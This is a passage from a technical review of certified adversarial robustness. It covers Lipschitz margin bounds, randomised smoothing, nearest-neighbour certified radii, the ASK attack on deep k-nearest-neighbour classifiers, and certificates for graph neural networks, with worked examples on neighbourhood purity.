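Each figure is the factor by which that step shrinks the guarantee. On the ordinary network, nearly all the shrinkage came from multiplying the layers' constants together, and very little from using one constant for the whole space. This suggests that the eightfold gain reported by Hein and Andriushchenko may come more from a better calculation than from real differences between local and global slopes. However, the networks differ, and Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the true slopes from the largest gradients they could find, so their estimates may be too low.

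Their training method adds √2cL to every logit except the true class's, so its logit must lead the others by enough to guarantee a radius of c. This raised the median guaranteed radius from 0.012 to 1.02. The bound is therefore much tighter on networks trained to satisfy it than on other networks, where it is loose.

### Why the logit margin can rank inputs wrongly

Suppose one photograph has a logit margin of 2, which shrinks by about 10 per unit of distance towards the decision boundary. A second has a margin of 1, which shrinks by about 2 per unit. The first photograph's label flips at a distance of about 0.2 and the second's at about 0.5, so the second is more than twice as robust despite having half the margin.

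A Lipschitz constant for the whole network does not prevent this. If the lead can never change faster than 10 per unit, then every input satisfies

logit margin ≤ 10 × input margin.

Both photographs satisfy this, with 2 ≤ 2 for the first and 1 ≤ 5 for the second, but their order is still reversed. Ngnawé and colleagues use this argument to show that Lipschitz continuity does not imply margin consistency, the property that logit margins and input margins rank inputs in the same order. Dividing both logit margins by 10 gives guaranteed radii of 0.2 and 0.1, so even a valid certificate ranks the two photographs in the wrong order.

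The inequality guarantees that, at a budget of 0.1, any input with a logit margin above 1 resists every attack. An input with a smaller logit margin may be fragile, or it may lie in a flat region where the margin shrinks slowly. How well the logit margin ranks real images by robustness depends on how much their slopes vary, which has to be measured.

### Giving every input the average slope

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, worked out what follows if the slopes hardly vary. They treated the logits as straight-line functions of the perturbation size along the gradient of the loss. If Γ(j) is the rate at which the logit of class j rises, the lead of the top class c over class j disappears at

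ε(j) = [z(c) − z(j)] / [Γ(j) − Γ(c)].

The formula again divides a lead by a slope. On MNIST test images, it closely matched the smallest successful perturbation when that perturbation was small. Cubuk and colleagues then simplified it by replacing each image's rates with dataset averages and keeping only the runner-up class. Keeping only the runner-up is reasonable for this attack, since more than 95% of successful single-step attacks with budgets below 50/255 changed the label to that class. The simplified predictions still correlated strongly with the actual perturbation sizes.

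If every input has the same slope, the share of inputs that an attack flips at budget ε equals the share whose logit margin is below a constant times ε. The number of inputs with nearly tied logits then determines how quickly accuracy starts to fall. Cubuk and colleagues calculated how common such near-ties are when logits are drawn independently from a single distribution. For a small gap Δ between the largest logit and the j-th largest, the probability density is proportional to Δ^(j−2). For the runner-up, j = 2 and the exponent is zero, so near-ties are about as common as slightly larger gaps. The share of flipped inputs should then grow in proportion to ε.

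The measured distributions had nearly the predicted shape, even though the logits of a trained network are not independent. Accuracy loss grew as ε^B, with B between 0.9 and 1.3, on models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even a linear model and a network that had memorised random labels fitted the pattern. Attacks aimed at the least likely class gave larger exponents, from 1.8 to 2.5, as expected if near-ties with that class are rare.

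Cubuk and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are common because many inputs have small logit margins. But their derivation only explains why the loss of accuracy starts out roughly proportional to the perturbation budget, not why the loss is so large, which also depends on the slope.

The result also concerns the most fragile inputs. On ImageNet models the pattern held for budgets below 0.2/255, less than a single step in pixel value in an ordinary image file. At that budget the models had already lost 10 to 25 percentage points of accuracy. At large budgets the loss levels off and the theory no longer applies, so it is of little use for explaining an image that resists perturbations of 8/255.

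In a further experiment, Cubuk and colleagues trained networks with a reward for confident predictions. Fewer inputs then had small logit margins, and attacks computed on the network itself succeeded less often. The networks did not become significantly more resistant to attacks computed on another network. Gradient masking, which high confidence can cause, would produce the same pattern.

### Randomised smoothing

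Randomised smoothing fixes the slope by changing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g. To classify an input, g considers copies of it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every entry, and returns the class that f gives most often. Let pA be the probability that f gives the top class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. Then g keeps its answer under every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

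R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)].

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, is about 1.28 at 0.9 and −1.28 at 0.1. With σ = 0.5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64, while probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give about 0.13.

The case of two classes shows where the formula comes from. Fix a perturbation δ. Of all the base classifiers that give the top class with probability pA under noise around x, the worst is the one that gives it with the lowest probability around x + δ. Cohen and colleagues show that this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x for a share pA of the noise to fall on the top class's side. If δ is shorter than that, more than half of the noise around x + δ still falls on that side, and g does not change its answer. With two classes, pB = 1 − pA,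 so this distance equals R.

Some classifier with the same pA and pB reaches the worst case, so nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone. If f is linear with two classes, g makes the same predictions as f, and R equals the true distance to the decision boundary.

The certified radius R from smoothing is also a lead divided by a slope. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability never changes faster than 1/σ per unit of distance. The lead Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) therefore falls at a rate of at most 2/σ, and dividing the lead by this rate gives R. This limit depends only on σ and is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by this class margin gives the same order as ranking them by certified radius. Their true distances from g's decision boundary may rank differently, because the lead can fall more slowly than the limit around some inputs.

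Two inputs with the same probability margin can have different radii. At σ = 0.5, top-two probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a radius of 0.13. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, with the rest split equally among seven other classes, also differ by 0.2 but give a radius of 0.19. Near certainty, small changes in probability affect the radius far more. If pA rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and pB falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the radius grows from 0.64 to 1.16.

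In practice nobody knows pA exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. They accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Their procedure sets pB to 1 − pA, so it certifies nothing when the top class has less than half the probability. The largest radius it can certify is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5, and every image whose 100,000 copies all get the same label receives that radius.

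The noise lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, one smoothed classifier labelled 67% of clean images correctly and certified 49% at a radius of 0.5. Another, with more noise, labelled 44% of clean images correctly and certified 12% at a radius of 3.0. Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images may misclassify noisy copies.

### A radius from the nearest neighbours

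A similar guarantee holds for a classifier that takes a majority vote among the k training examples nearest to the input. With two classes and an odd k, a majority needs m = (k + 1)/2 votes. Let a be the distance from the input to its m-th nearest training example of the same class, and b the distance to its m-th nearest example of the opposing class. The vote is correct when a is smaller than b.

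Now move the input by δ. By the triangle inequality, its distance to any training example changes by at most ‖δ‖. At least m same-class examples are still within a + ‖δ‖, and the m-th nearest opposing example is no closer than b − ‖δ‖. If a + ‖δ‖ is less than b − ‖δ‖, at least m same-class examples are closer than the m-th opposing one, so the opposing class cannot win a majority. The label therefore survives every perturbation smaller than

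r = (b − a)/2.

The difference b − a is a class margin measured in distances. Moving the input by one unit reduces this margin by at most 2, because a can grow by at most 1 and b can shrink by at most 1. This bound doesn't require calculating any slopes.

Neighbourhood purity discards the distances. The table gives three hypothetical inputs with k = 5, so m = 3.

| Input | Distances to same-class examples | Distances to opposing examples | Purity | Guaranteed radius |
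|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.3, 2.5, 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 6.0, 6.5, 7.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| C | 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 1.5, 6.5, 7.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

Inputs A and B have the same purity, but B's guaranteed radius is more than eight times larger. Input C is less pure than A because of a single opposing example nearby, which cannot outvote the others. These radii are lower bounds, but A's can be exact. If A's same-class examples lie in one direction and the opposing examples in the opposite direction, moving A by just over 0.3 flips the vote. With the same arrangement, B's vote would not change for movements up to 2.5.

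If purity is above one half, the vote is correct and, apart from exact ties, the radius is greater than zero. Purity over a wide neighbourhood can also give a minimum radius for a classifier that uses fewer neighbours. Suppose the nearest 50 examples are all cats, the first at a distance of 2.0 and the last at 3.0. Every example of another class is then at least 3.0 away, so a perturbation smaller than (3.0 − 2.0)/2 = 0.5 cannot change the prediction of a classifier that uses only the nearest neighbour.

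### Sharper bounds and exact distances

The bound (b − a)/2 assumes the worst possible arrangement of the examples. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, use their actual positions. To bring an input closer to an opposing example than to a same-class one, an attacker must cross the plane halfway between the two examples. If they are a distance s apart, the ℓ2 distance from the input to that plane is

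(b² − a²) / (2s).

With a = 2.0 and b = 2.6, the distance is 0.3 if the two examples lie on directly opposite sides of the input, so that s = 4.6. If the examples are 1.5 apart, the distance is 0.92. Since s cannot exceed a + b, the distance is never less than (b − a)/2.

Wang, Liu and colleagues compute the exact input margin for a classifier that uses a single nearest neighbour. For each example of an opposing class, they find the smallest movement that brings the input closer to that example than to any example of the input's own class. The smallest of these movements is the margin. Each search is a convex quadratic problem, solvable in polynomial time, whereas the corresponding problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. On 100 MNIST images, the exact margin averaged 1.491 and the lower bound from halfway planes averaged 1.370.

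With more neighbours, the exact calculation takes too much computation. On images of the digits 0 and 8, the average lower bound fell slightly, from 2.268 with one neighbour to 2.183 with nine, while the perturbation needed by the best attack rose from 2.494 to 3.786. With nine neighbours, these bounds are too far apart to show whether the extra neighbours made the classifier more robust, although Wang, Liu and colleagues call them tight.

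They also compared the nearest-neighbour classifier with a small convolutional network on MNIST. Without an attack, the network had the lower error, 1.07% against 3.41%. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the nearest-neighbour classifier's exact error was 27.06%, while attacks on the network produced an error of 81.68%.

### Mixed labels and the number of neighbours

The bound (b − a)/2 applies to a fixed training set. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, study how the radius changes as the training set grows. They write η(x) for the probability that an example at x has label 1 rather than 0. η is exactly 0 or 1 in a pure region, and between 0 and 1 in a mixed region because similar inputs there sometimes have different labels.

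If k stays constant as the data grows, the radius at any point in a mixed region shrinks to zero, provided that η and the data vary smoothly there. The proof uses a tiny ball around the input. With enough data, the ball contains many separate clusters of k examples. Each cluster has some chance of carrying only label 1 and some chance of carrying only label 0, so eventually both kinds occur. The vote is 1 at the centre of one cluster and 0 at the centre of the other, so the ball contains a successful perturbation.

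Accuracy can stay fairly high even as the radius tends to zero. If η is 0.9 everywhere, a single-nearest-neighbour classifier is right about 82% of the time. But the result may take far more data to appear than a real dataset contains. With k = 5 and η = 0.9, a cluster of five zeros has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so the ball would need about 300,000 clusters to contain one with 95% probability.

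A larger k averages out the stray labels. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that if k grows at least as fast as √(d n log n), where d is the number of input entries and n the number of training examples, the regions where the classifier is robust approach those of the Bayes optimal classifier. That classifier always picks the more probable label, which gives it the lowest possible error rate. The required k can be very large. For the pixels of CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, the expression is about 41,000 even without its constant factors, which is most of the training set. The behaviour for values of k between these two extremes is an open question.

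In these results, the effect of label purity on robustness depends on the classifier. A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses few neighbours and has plenty of data is fragile in a region where 90% of the labels agree. The Bayes optimal classifier is robust in the same region as long as the majority label stays the same throughout. Its robustness radius at a point depends on how far the region with that majority extends, and is the same whether the majority is 70% or 100%.

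Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also propose getting this robustness with a single neighbour by deleting training examples. They keep an example if its label, and that of every example within a distance r, agrees with a clear local majority. They then keep as many of the others as they can without leaving two oppositely labelled examples within r of each other. In a talk also titled *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Chaudhuri gives the example of a region where 70% of labels are positive and 30% negative. In the limit of unlimited data, the modified classifier is robust throughout this region, while the ordinary one is robust nowhere in it.

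In experiments, the modified classifier resisted attacks better than the ordinary one on two datasets, one with two entries per input and the other with seven. On images of the digits 1 and 7, with 784 entries per input and 2,000 training examples, it did slightly worse against small perturbations and better against large ones. This fits the theory, which requires training examples to be dense around each input, but the experiments covered only three datasets.

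### From features back to pixels

All these radii hold in the space where distances to neighbours are measured. Classifiers that vote on a network's representations, such as the one in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), avoid the low accuracy of voting on pixels, but an attacker still changes pixels. A guarantee in feature space must therefore be converted into one about pixel changes.

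If the feature extractor h is Lipschitz with constant H, a perturbation of size ‖δ‖ moves the features by at most H‖δ‖. A radius of r in feature space then guarantees a radius of at least r/H in pixels. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove a version of this for the usual linear last layer:

d(x) ≥ min over j ≠ c of [z(c) − z(j)] / (H ‖w(c) − w(j)‖2).

The lead divided by the weight difference is the exact distance to the boundary in feature space, and H converts it to pixels.

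Converting a feature radius into a pixel guarantee can reverse a ranking, just as differences in slope can. If one photograph has a feature radius of 2.5 and the network stretches distances around it by a factor of up to 50, the pixel guarantee is 0.05. Another photograph with a feature radius of 0.3 and a local stretch of up to 2 has a guarantee of 0.15. The scale of the features is also arbitrary. Multiplying every feature by ten makes the radius r and the stretch H ten times larger and leaves the pixel guarantee unchanged. Purity doesn't change with scale either, but it doesn't measure the stretch.

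Dividing by H may also underestimate robustness, because the nearest boundary point in feature space may not be the representation of any image. In that case, an attacker cannot reach that point by changing pixels and has to move the representation farther to cross the boundary.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that distances in feature space would rank inputs correctly if the network stretched distances by about the same factor around every input, at least in the direction of the boundary. Neither ordinary nor adversarial training enforces this directly. But on the robust models they examined, images with larger input margins also tended to have features further from those of their nearest adversarial counterparts.

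## Neighbours' labels in failed attacks and certified graph nodes

A pure neighbourhood in feature space guarantees little against changes to pixels, but it may still be a useful sign of resistance. The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who designed the adversarial soft k-nearest neighbour (ASK) attack against neighbour voting and compared the images on which it succeeded with those on which it failed.

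### Attacking a vote among neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel proposed the classifier under attack in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018). It starts from an ordinary trained network and changes only the way of predicting. If p(l, c) is the share of an image's nearest neighbours at a chosen layer l that belong to class c, the prediction is

argmax over c of Σ over l of p(l, c),

the class with the largest total share. Papernot and McDaniel wanted the training data to support every prediction. If an image's neighbours are cats at one layer and trucks at another, the vote splits and the confidence falls.

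Gradient attacks work badly on such a vote. Each neighbour either counts or does not, so a tiny change to the image usually leaves the vote unchanged. The gradient is then zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Earlier attacks replaced the vote with something smoother. Sitawarin and Wagner, in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019), used a heuristic that moves the image towards examples of a wrong class. *AdvKnn* (2019) describes an attack that trains a small network to imitate the distribution of the neighbours' labels.

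The ASK attack replaces the count with average similarities:

1. At the chosen layer, find the K training images of each class that are nearest to the original image.
2. For each class c, compute s(c), the average similarity between the perturbed image and those K images.
3. Divide every s(c) by a constant τ, the temperature, and turn the results into shares with softmax.
4. Move the image in the direction that lowers the true class's share, stay within the budget, and repeat.

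The loss that the attack maximises is

L = −log [ exp(s(y)/τ) / Σ over c of exp(s(c)/τ) ],

where y is the true class. With several layers, the attack maximises a weighted sum of their losses. This is ordinary cross-entropy with similarities in place of logits. At τ = 0.03, the value for the CIFAR-10 experiments, the cat photograph's similarity gap of 0.12 over the dogs has the same effect as a logit margin of 4. If the trucks are much less similar, the cat's share is about 98% and the loss is 0.018. If a perturbation brings the cat and dog similarities level, the loss rises to 0.69.

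### Fewer resistant images under the new attack

Wang and colleagues adversarially trained VGG16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and attacked it with a budget of 8/255. The classifier took a vote among five neighbours, drawn from 20,000 training images spread evenly over the ten classes. The vote took place at the third block of convolutional layers (Conv 3), the fourth (Conv 4) or both, because these blocks had the highest robust accuracy. Every attack ran for 20 steps on each of the 10,000 test images.

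They repeated the comparison on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, with a different network trained at 2/255. The figures are accuracies in percent at 8/255, with cosine similarity.

| Dataset and layers | ASK attack | Imitation network | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Conv 4 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 50.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Conv 3 and 4 | 41.0 | 54.1 | 54.9 |
| Imagenette, Conv 4 | 26.7 | 44.9 | 56.5 |
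| Imagenette, Conv 3 and 4 | 34.5 | 50.5 | 58.4 |

On Conv 4 of the CIFAR-10 network, at least 1,380 of the 10,000 test images survived the imitation attack but not the ASK attack. That is more than a quarter of the images that had looked resistant under the imitation attack.

Some of the remaining 36.7% may be vulnerable too. Running the attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy only to 35.96%, so few attacks failed because they stopped too early. But a PGD attack on the network's ordinary output, without any vote, lowered accuracy to 31.65%. Either the vote is slightly more robust than the ordinary output, or the attack on the vote is slightly weaker.

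The attack also depends on knowing where the classifier votes. Wang and colleagues expected it to work without that knowledge because of a bound they proved on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. With C classes and a loss of L, the mutual information between the perturbed image and the reference images of its own class is at least log(C − 1) − L. A low loss therefore guarantees that the image still reveals its class, but a high loss doesn't guarantee that the image hides it, because the mutual information may be far above the bound.

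The attack transferred only partly. When the classifier voted at Conv 4, an attack aimed at both blocks reduced accuracy to 37.1%, slightly above the result for an attack aimed at Conv 4 alone. An attack aimed only at Conv 3 reduced it to 55.2%. Guessing the wrong number of neighbours weakened the attack less than targeting the wrong block. When the classifier used 75 neighbours at both blocks, accuracy was 40.8% if the attacker also used 75 and 46.8% if the attacker used 15.

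### The neighbourhoods of images that survived

Wang and colleagues then compared the attack's failures with its successes. They report the similarity gap and the confidence of a vote among 50 neighbours. This confidence equals neighbourhood purity when the true class wins the vote.

| Measure | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of exactly 1 | 86.89% of images | 22.91% of images |
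| Confidence above 0.95 | 93.57% of images | 33.88% of images |
| Average similarity gap (cosine) | 0.1555 | 0.0519 |

Most of the surviving images had 50 neighbours of one class, and their average similarity gap was three times as large. Wang and colleagues conclude that these images are hard to attack because they lie in compact groups of their own class. They also thought that the surviving images showed more distinctive features of their class. A surviving truck, for instance, looked more "stereoscopic". This is only an impression, since nobody rated the images without knowing which had survived.

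The percentages are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues give no counts and do not name the dataset or the layer. The layer could matter a great deal, since Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, found that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in neighbour voting grows dramatically in deeper layers. A deep layer that separates the classes well may therefore give many images pure neighbourhoods without making them resistant to attack.

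Wang and colleagues also do not explain whether the successes include images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Such images would lower the average purity of the successes even though the attack did not cause the errors.

### How often a pure image resists

The table gives the share of resistant images that are pure. To predict resistance, we need the share of pure images that resist, which also depends on how often the attack fails. Suppose the attack fails on 37% of images, as it did on Conv 4 of the CIFAR-10 network. Of 1,000 images, 370 would resist and 630 would not.

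| | Resist | Do not resist | Share that resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 neighbours agree | 321 | 144 | 69% |
| At least one neighbour disagrees | 49 | 486 | 9% |

By Bayes' rule, full agreement raises the chance of resistance from 37% to 69%, and any disagreement lowers it to 9%. Disagreement is the more reliable sign, because less than a tenth of images with any disagreement resist, while nearly a third of those with full agreement still flip. If the attack failed on only 26.7% of images, as on Conv 4 of the Imagenette network, the same rates of agreement among resistant and flipped images would give chances of resistance of 58% with full agreement and 6% with any disagreement.

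In a vote at one layer, a confidence above 0.95 but below 1 means that one or two of the 50 neighbours disagree. Based on the row for confidence above 0.95, about 25 of the resistant images and 69 of the others fall in this group, so only 26% of the group resists. Resistance was much lower here with even one or two opposing neighbours, which suggests that such images usually lie near a border with another class, although a single opposing neighbour can be harmless in theory.

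The network's ordinary output misclassifies about 16% of clean images. To estimate the effect of these initial mistakes, suppose that the successes include 160 such images per 1,000, none of them with 50 neighbours of the true class. Removing them leaves the figure for pure images at 69% and raises the figure for the others from 9% to 13%, so initial mistakes on this scale cannot explain most of the difference.

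### Purity as the classifier's own confidence

A more serious objection is that the attacked classifier decides by a vote among neighbours. If the five neighbours that vote come from 50 that all belong to the true class, the attacker has to replace at least three of the five with images from outside the original 50. If two of the five already belong to a single wrong class, replacing one of the others can be enough. Purity therefore partly measures how many neighbours the attacker has to replace, and the finding is close to the claim that confident predictions are harder to flip. It doesn't establish that purity would identify images that resist an attack on a network's ordinary output, which doesn't depend on a vote among neighbours.

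The similarity gap is even more closely connected to the attack, because the ASK loss directly reduces it. At a temperature of 0.03, the average gaps of 0.1555 and 0.0519 correspond to logit margins of about 5.2 and 1.7, so the images that survived started much further from a tie on the scale the attack uses.

The comparison also cannot separate the two indicators. An image with a large similarity gap will usually have a pure neighbourhood, so either measure could account for the difference in the other. It would be useful to test whether, among fully pure images, those with larger gaps resist more often. In the illustration above, 144 of 465 pure images flip. Small similarity gaps might explain many of these flips, but so might a network that stretches distances unusually far around those images. Wang and colleagues give only the average gap for each outcome, which isn't enough to decide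 between these explanations.

Finally, they measured purity on images whose outcome they already knew. Testing whether purity predicts an attack's failure would require choosing the layer, the number of neighbours and the threshold on one set of images and counting the attack's failures on another. The 69% may be too high or too low for new images, and it applies to one attack at one budget.

### Neighbours in a graph

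Research on graphs avoids two of these problems. The links in the data define each node's neighbours, so researchers don't have to choose a feature space. Certificates can also replace failed attacks as evidence of robustness.

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them. In Cora-ML, a common test case, the nodes are 2,995 scientific papers and the 8,416 edges are citations. Each paper belongs to one of seven topics and has 2,879 attributes, each equal to 0 or 1, which record the words it contains. The classifier learns from the topics of a few papers and predicts the rest.

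A graph neural network makes these predictions by message passing. Each layer replaces a node's features with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' features, then applies learned weights. After two layers, a paper's logits depend on every paper up to two links away, its two-hop neighbourhood. An attacker can therefore change the predicted label of one paper by editing another.

A small example shows why the neighbours' classes matter. Suppose each paper scores +1 if its words suggest topic A and −1 if they suggest topic B. The classifier averages the scores of a paper and its direct neighbours, and predicts A if the result is positive. Two papers of topic A each score +1 and have four neighbours. The average is 1 for the paper whose neighbours all score +1, and 0.2 for the paper with two neighbours at +1 and two at −1.

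Each time an attacker edits enough words to turn one of the five scores from +1 to −1, the average falls by 0.4. The paper with the mixed neighbourhood flips after one such change, when its average reaches −0.2. The average for the paper with the pure neighbourhood falls to 0.6, then 0.2, and the paper flips only after the third change.

In this example, the average equals twice the purity minus 1, if purity counts the paper itself, so purity and the class margin are the same quantity on different scales. The two can differ in real networks, which use graded features and learned weights, but the calculation still uses the neighbours directly. Purity can therefore contribute to a graph node's robustness. An ordinary image classifier does not use its training images after training, so purity can only indicate an image's robustness.

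### Purity among certified nodes

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, developed certificates against changes to the attributes. They limit the attacker in two ways. The attacker may change at most q attributes of any one node, where q is 1% of the number of attributes, or about 28 words on Cora-ML, and at most Q attributes in the whole neighbourhood. For a node of class y*, the worst-case margin over another class y is

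m(y*, y) = min over allowed changes of [z(y*) − z(y)].

If this is positive for every other class, no allowed change can flip the label.

Computing the exact minimum would take too long, because the attributes are discrete and the network is not linear. Zügner and Günnemann replace the function max(x, 0) in the network with a set of linear inequalities, and let attributes take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear program that can be solved efficiently. Its minimum is never above the true one, so a positive minimum certifies the node. The same calculation gives a candidate set of damaging changes, which they test on the real network to look for a counterexample. At every budget, the two methods together left at most 30% of nodes undecided.

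For models with ordinary training, Zügner and Günnemann certified less than 55% of nodes on Cora-ML against large changes (Q = 12) and found counterexamples for about a quarter. On Citeseer, another citation graph, they certified less than 20% and found counterexamples for two thirds.

They also found that almost all of the most robust nodes on Cora-ML, those with a certificate for Q ≥ 50, had a neighbourhood purity of at least 80%. Because only about 28 changes can be made to one paper, a budget of 50 lets the attacker edit at least two papers. No attack within that budget can change the label of a certified node, so a weak attack cannot explain the result, though it might explain the ASK failures.

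Like the ASK percentages, the finding goes from robustness to purity, and it concerns few nodes. Chen, Marussy and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, tested a newer method on networks from the earlier study. On Cora, it certified 55.16% of nodes at a budget of 10 and 11.45% at a budget of 30. The share at 50 must be lower still. About 80% of the graph's links join papers of the same class, so high purity is probably common. If 60% of nodes had a purity of at least 80% and 5% had certificates for Q ≥ 50, at most about 8% of the pure nodes could have one. High purity would then be almost necessary for this degree of robustness, but far from sufficient.

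The share of certified nodes also depends on the method. At a budget of 30 on Cora, the method of Zügner and Günnemann certified 11.22% of nodes, and a faster but cruder one certified 0.13%. Chen and colleagues also found an error in the 2019 program. The error weakened the search for counterexamples and so left too many nodes undecided, but it did not affect the certificates, so the purity finding still holds.

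### What purity means in a graph

Zügner and Günnemann define purity as the share of nodes in the two-hop neighbourhood to which the classifier assigns the same class. This differs from the measure in the ASK study in several ways:

| | ASK study | Graph study |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a neighbour | Training images closest in a feature space | Nodes up to two links away |
| Number of neighbours | 50 for every image | Varies from node to node |
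| Class of a neighbour | Its label in the training data | The classifier's prediction |
| Evidence of robustness | An attack failed | A certificate exists |

The graph measure is partly circular because it uses predicted classes. Two linked papers share many neighbours, so the classifier averages much of the same information for both and tends to give them the same class. If it puts a whole group of papers in the wrong topic, every paper in the group can have a purity of 1. Those wrong predictions may also be robust, because a certificate applies to whatever class the model predicts. In graphs as elsewhere, high purity based on predictions indicates a stable answer, which may still be wrong.

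The number of neighbours also affects what a given purity means. A node with only two others in its neighbourhood can have a purity of 0, 0.5 or 1, so a purity of 1 rests on two predictions. Zügner and Günnemann found that nodes with a medium number of links seemed the most robust. They explain that each neighbour of a node with few links has a large influence, while an attacker can make changes in many places around a node with many links. In the averaging example, turning one score from +1 to −1 lowers the average by 1 if the paper has one neighbour and by only 0.1 if it has 19. But with 19 neighbours, the attacker can choose among 20 papers and edit the words with the most effect.

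*Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) also reports that existing defences for graph neural networks tend to protect nodes with few links less well. The weakness of nodes with many links may depend more on the type of attack, since studies of attacks on links have generally found such nodes more robust.

### Adding and removing links

An attacker may also change the graph itself, for instance by adding a false citation. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, certify nodes against such changes for a model that keeps a node's attributes separate from its links. A neural network first computes logits h(u) for every node u from that node's attributes alone. The model then averages them, so the lead of class a over class b at node v is

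lead(v) = Σ over u of π(v, u) [h(u, a) − h(u, b)].

The weight π(v, u) is the share of time that an imaginary walker spends at u while following links at random and regularly jumping back to v. Changing a link redirects the walker and so alters the weights, but not the logits h(u).

This simple structure allows exact certificates when the attacker has a separate budget for each node. Every node without a certificate is then provably vulnerable, so neither a weak attack nor a loose bound can distort the comparison. Bojchevski and Günnemann again found that nodes with purer two-hop neighbourhoods were more robust. These nodes tended to have a high worst-case margin, which the certificate requires.

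The averaging example shows why. If a paper and its four neighbours all score +1, removing any link leaves the average at 1. In the mixed neighbourhood, removing one neighbour that scores +1 lowers the average from 0.2 to 0, a tie. Adding a link to a paper that scores −1 also produces a tie in the mixed neighbourhood, but lowers the pure one's average only to 0.67. In this example, an attacker can therefore lower the average of a completely pure neighbourhood only by adding links. Bojchevski and Günnemann likewise certified far more nodes when the attacker could only remove links.

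They also made nodes more robust by having the walker jump back to its starting node more often, which gives the neighbours less weight. Accuracy fell by no more than 0.5%. A model can therefore become more robust to changed links by relying less on neighbours, even if the purity of its neighbourhoods stays the same.

### When linked nodes belong to different classes

In citation graphs, most links join nodes of the same class, a property called homophily. In some other networks, such as those linking predators to prey, most links join different classes. The association between purity and robustness might not hold in these networks, because mixed neighbours are normal and a classifier may learn to use the differences.

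Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) analyse this case for a simplified two-layer linear network in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*. They prove that when most links join nodes of the same class, a single change can harm a prediction only by making the neighbourhood less pure, either by adding a link to another class or by removing one to the node's own class. Many changes that lower purity do no harm.

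When few links join nodes of the same class, an effective attack still has to lower purity if either the target or the node at the other end of the changed link has few links. If both have many, the attack may have to raise purity instead. For example, suppose there are five classes, the target has 10 links and the second node has 20. By the formula of Zhu and colleagues, if fewer than about 8% of each node's neighbours share its class, the attacker can do damage only by linking the target to a node of its own class or removing a link to a node of another class.

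To test the theory, they ran Nettack with one change per target node. Nettack is an attack that uses a substitute model to pick damaging changes. The table shows the attacks that worked.

| Graph | Links within a class | Effective attacks | Lowered purity by true class | Lowered purity by predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80% | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| Pubmed | 80% | 153 | 100% | 100% |
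| Citeseer | 74% | 121 | 100% | 100% |
| FB100, a social network | 53% | 112 | 50% | 100% |
| Snap Patents | 13% | 51 | 65% | 100% |

All but one of the effective attacks added a link. On the last two graphs, many of the added links joined nodes of the same true class, one of which the model had misclassified. The effect depended on the class the model predicted, which supports Zügner and Günnemann's definition of purity, although that definition is partly circular.

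Every effective attack lowered purity in this sense, even on the patent graph, where only 13% of links join nodes of the same class. But the experiment did not really test the exception in the theory, which requires both nodes to have many links, because Nettack almost always chose a node with one or two links for the other end.

The model's design also matters. Zhu and colleagues compared standard graph networks with networks that process a node's own features separately from its neighbours'. In the averaging example, such a model might give half the weight to the paper itself and half to the average of its neighbours. After an attacker adds one opposing neighbour to four agreeing ones, the result is 0.8 instead of 0.67.

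On Cora, Nettack could make one change for each link the target had, and it acted before training. A standard network and one with separate processing each classified 82.78% of the targets correctly on the clean graph. Under attack, accuracy fell to 18.33% for the standard network and 38.89% for the one with separate processing. On Citeseer and the patent graph, a network that ignored the links did better under attack than every graph network tested. The same node, with the same neighbours, can therefore resist an attack on one model and not on another.

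### Purity and attacks on the training data

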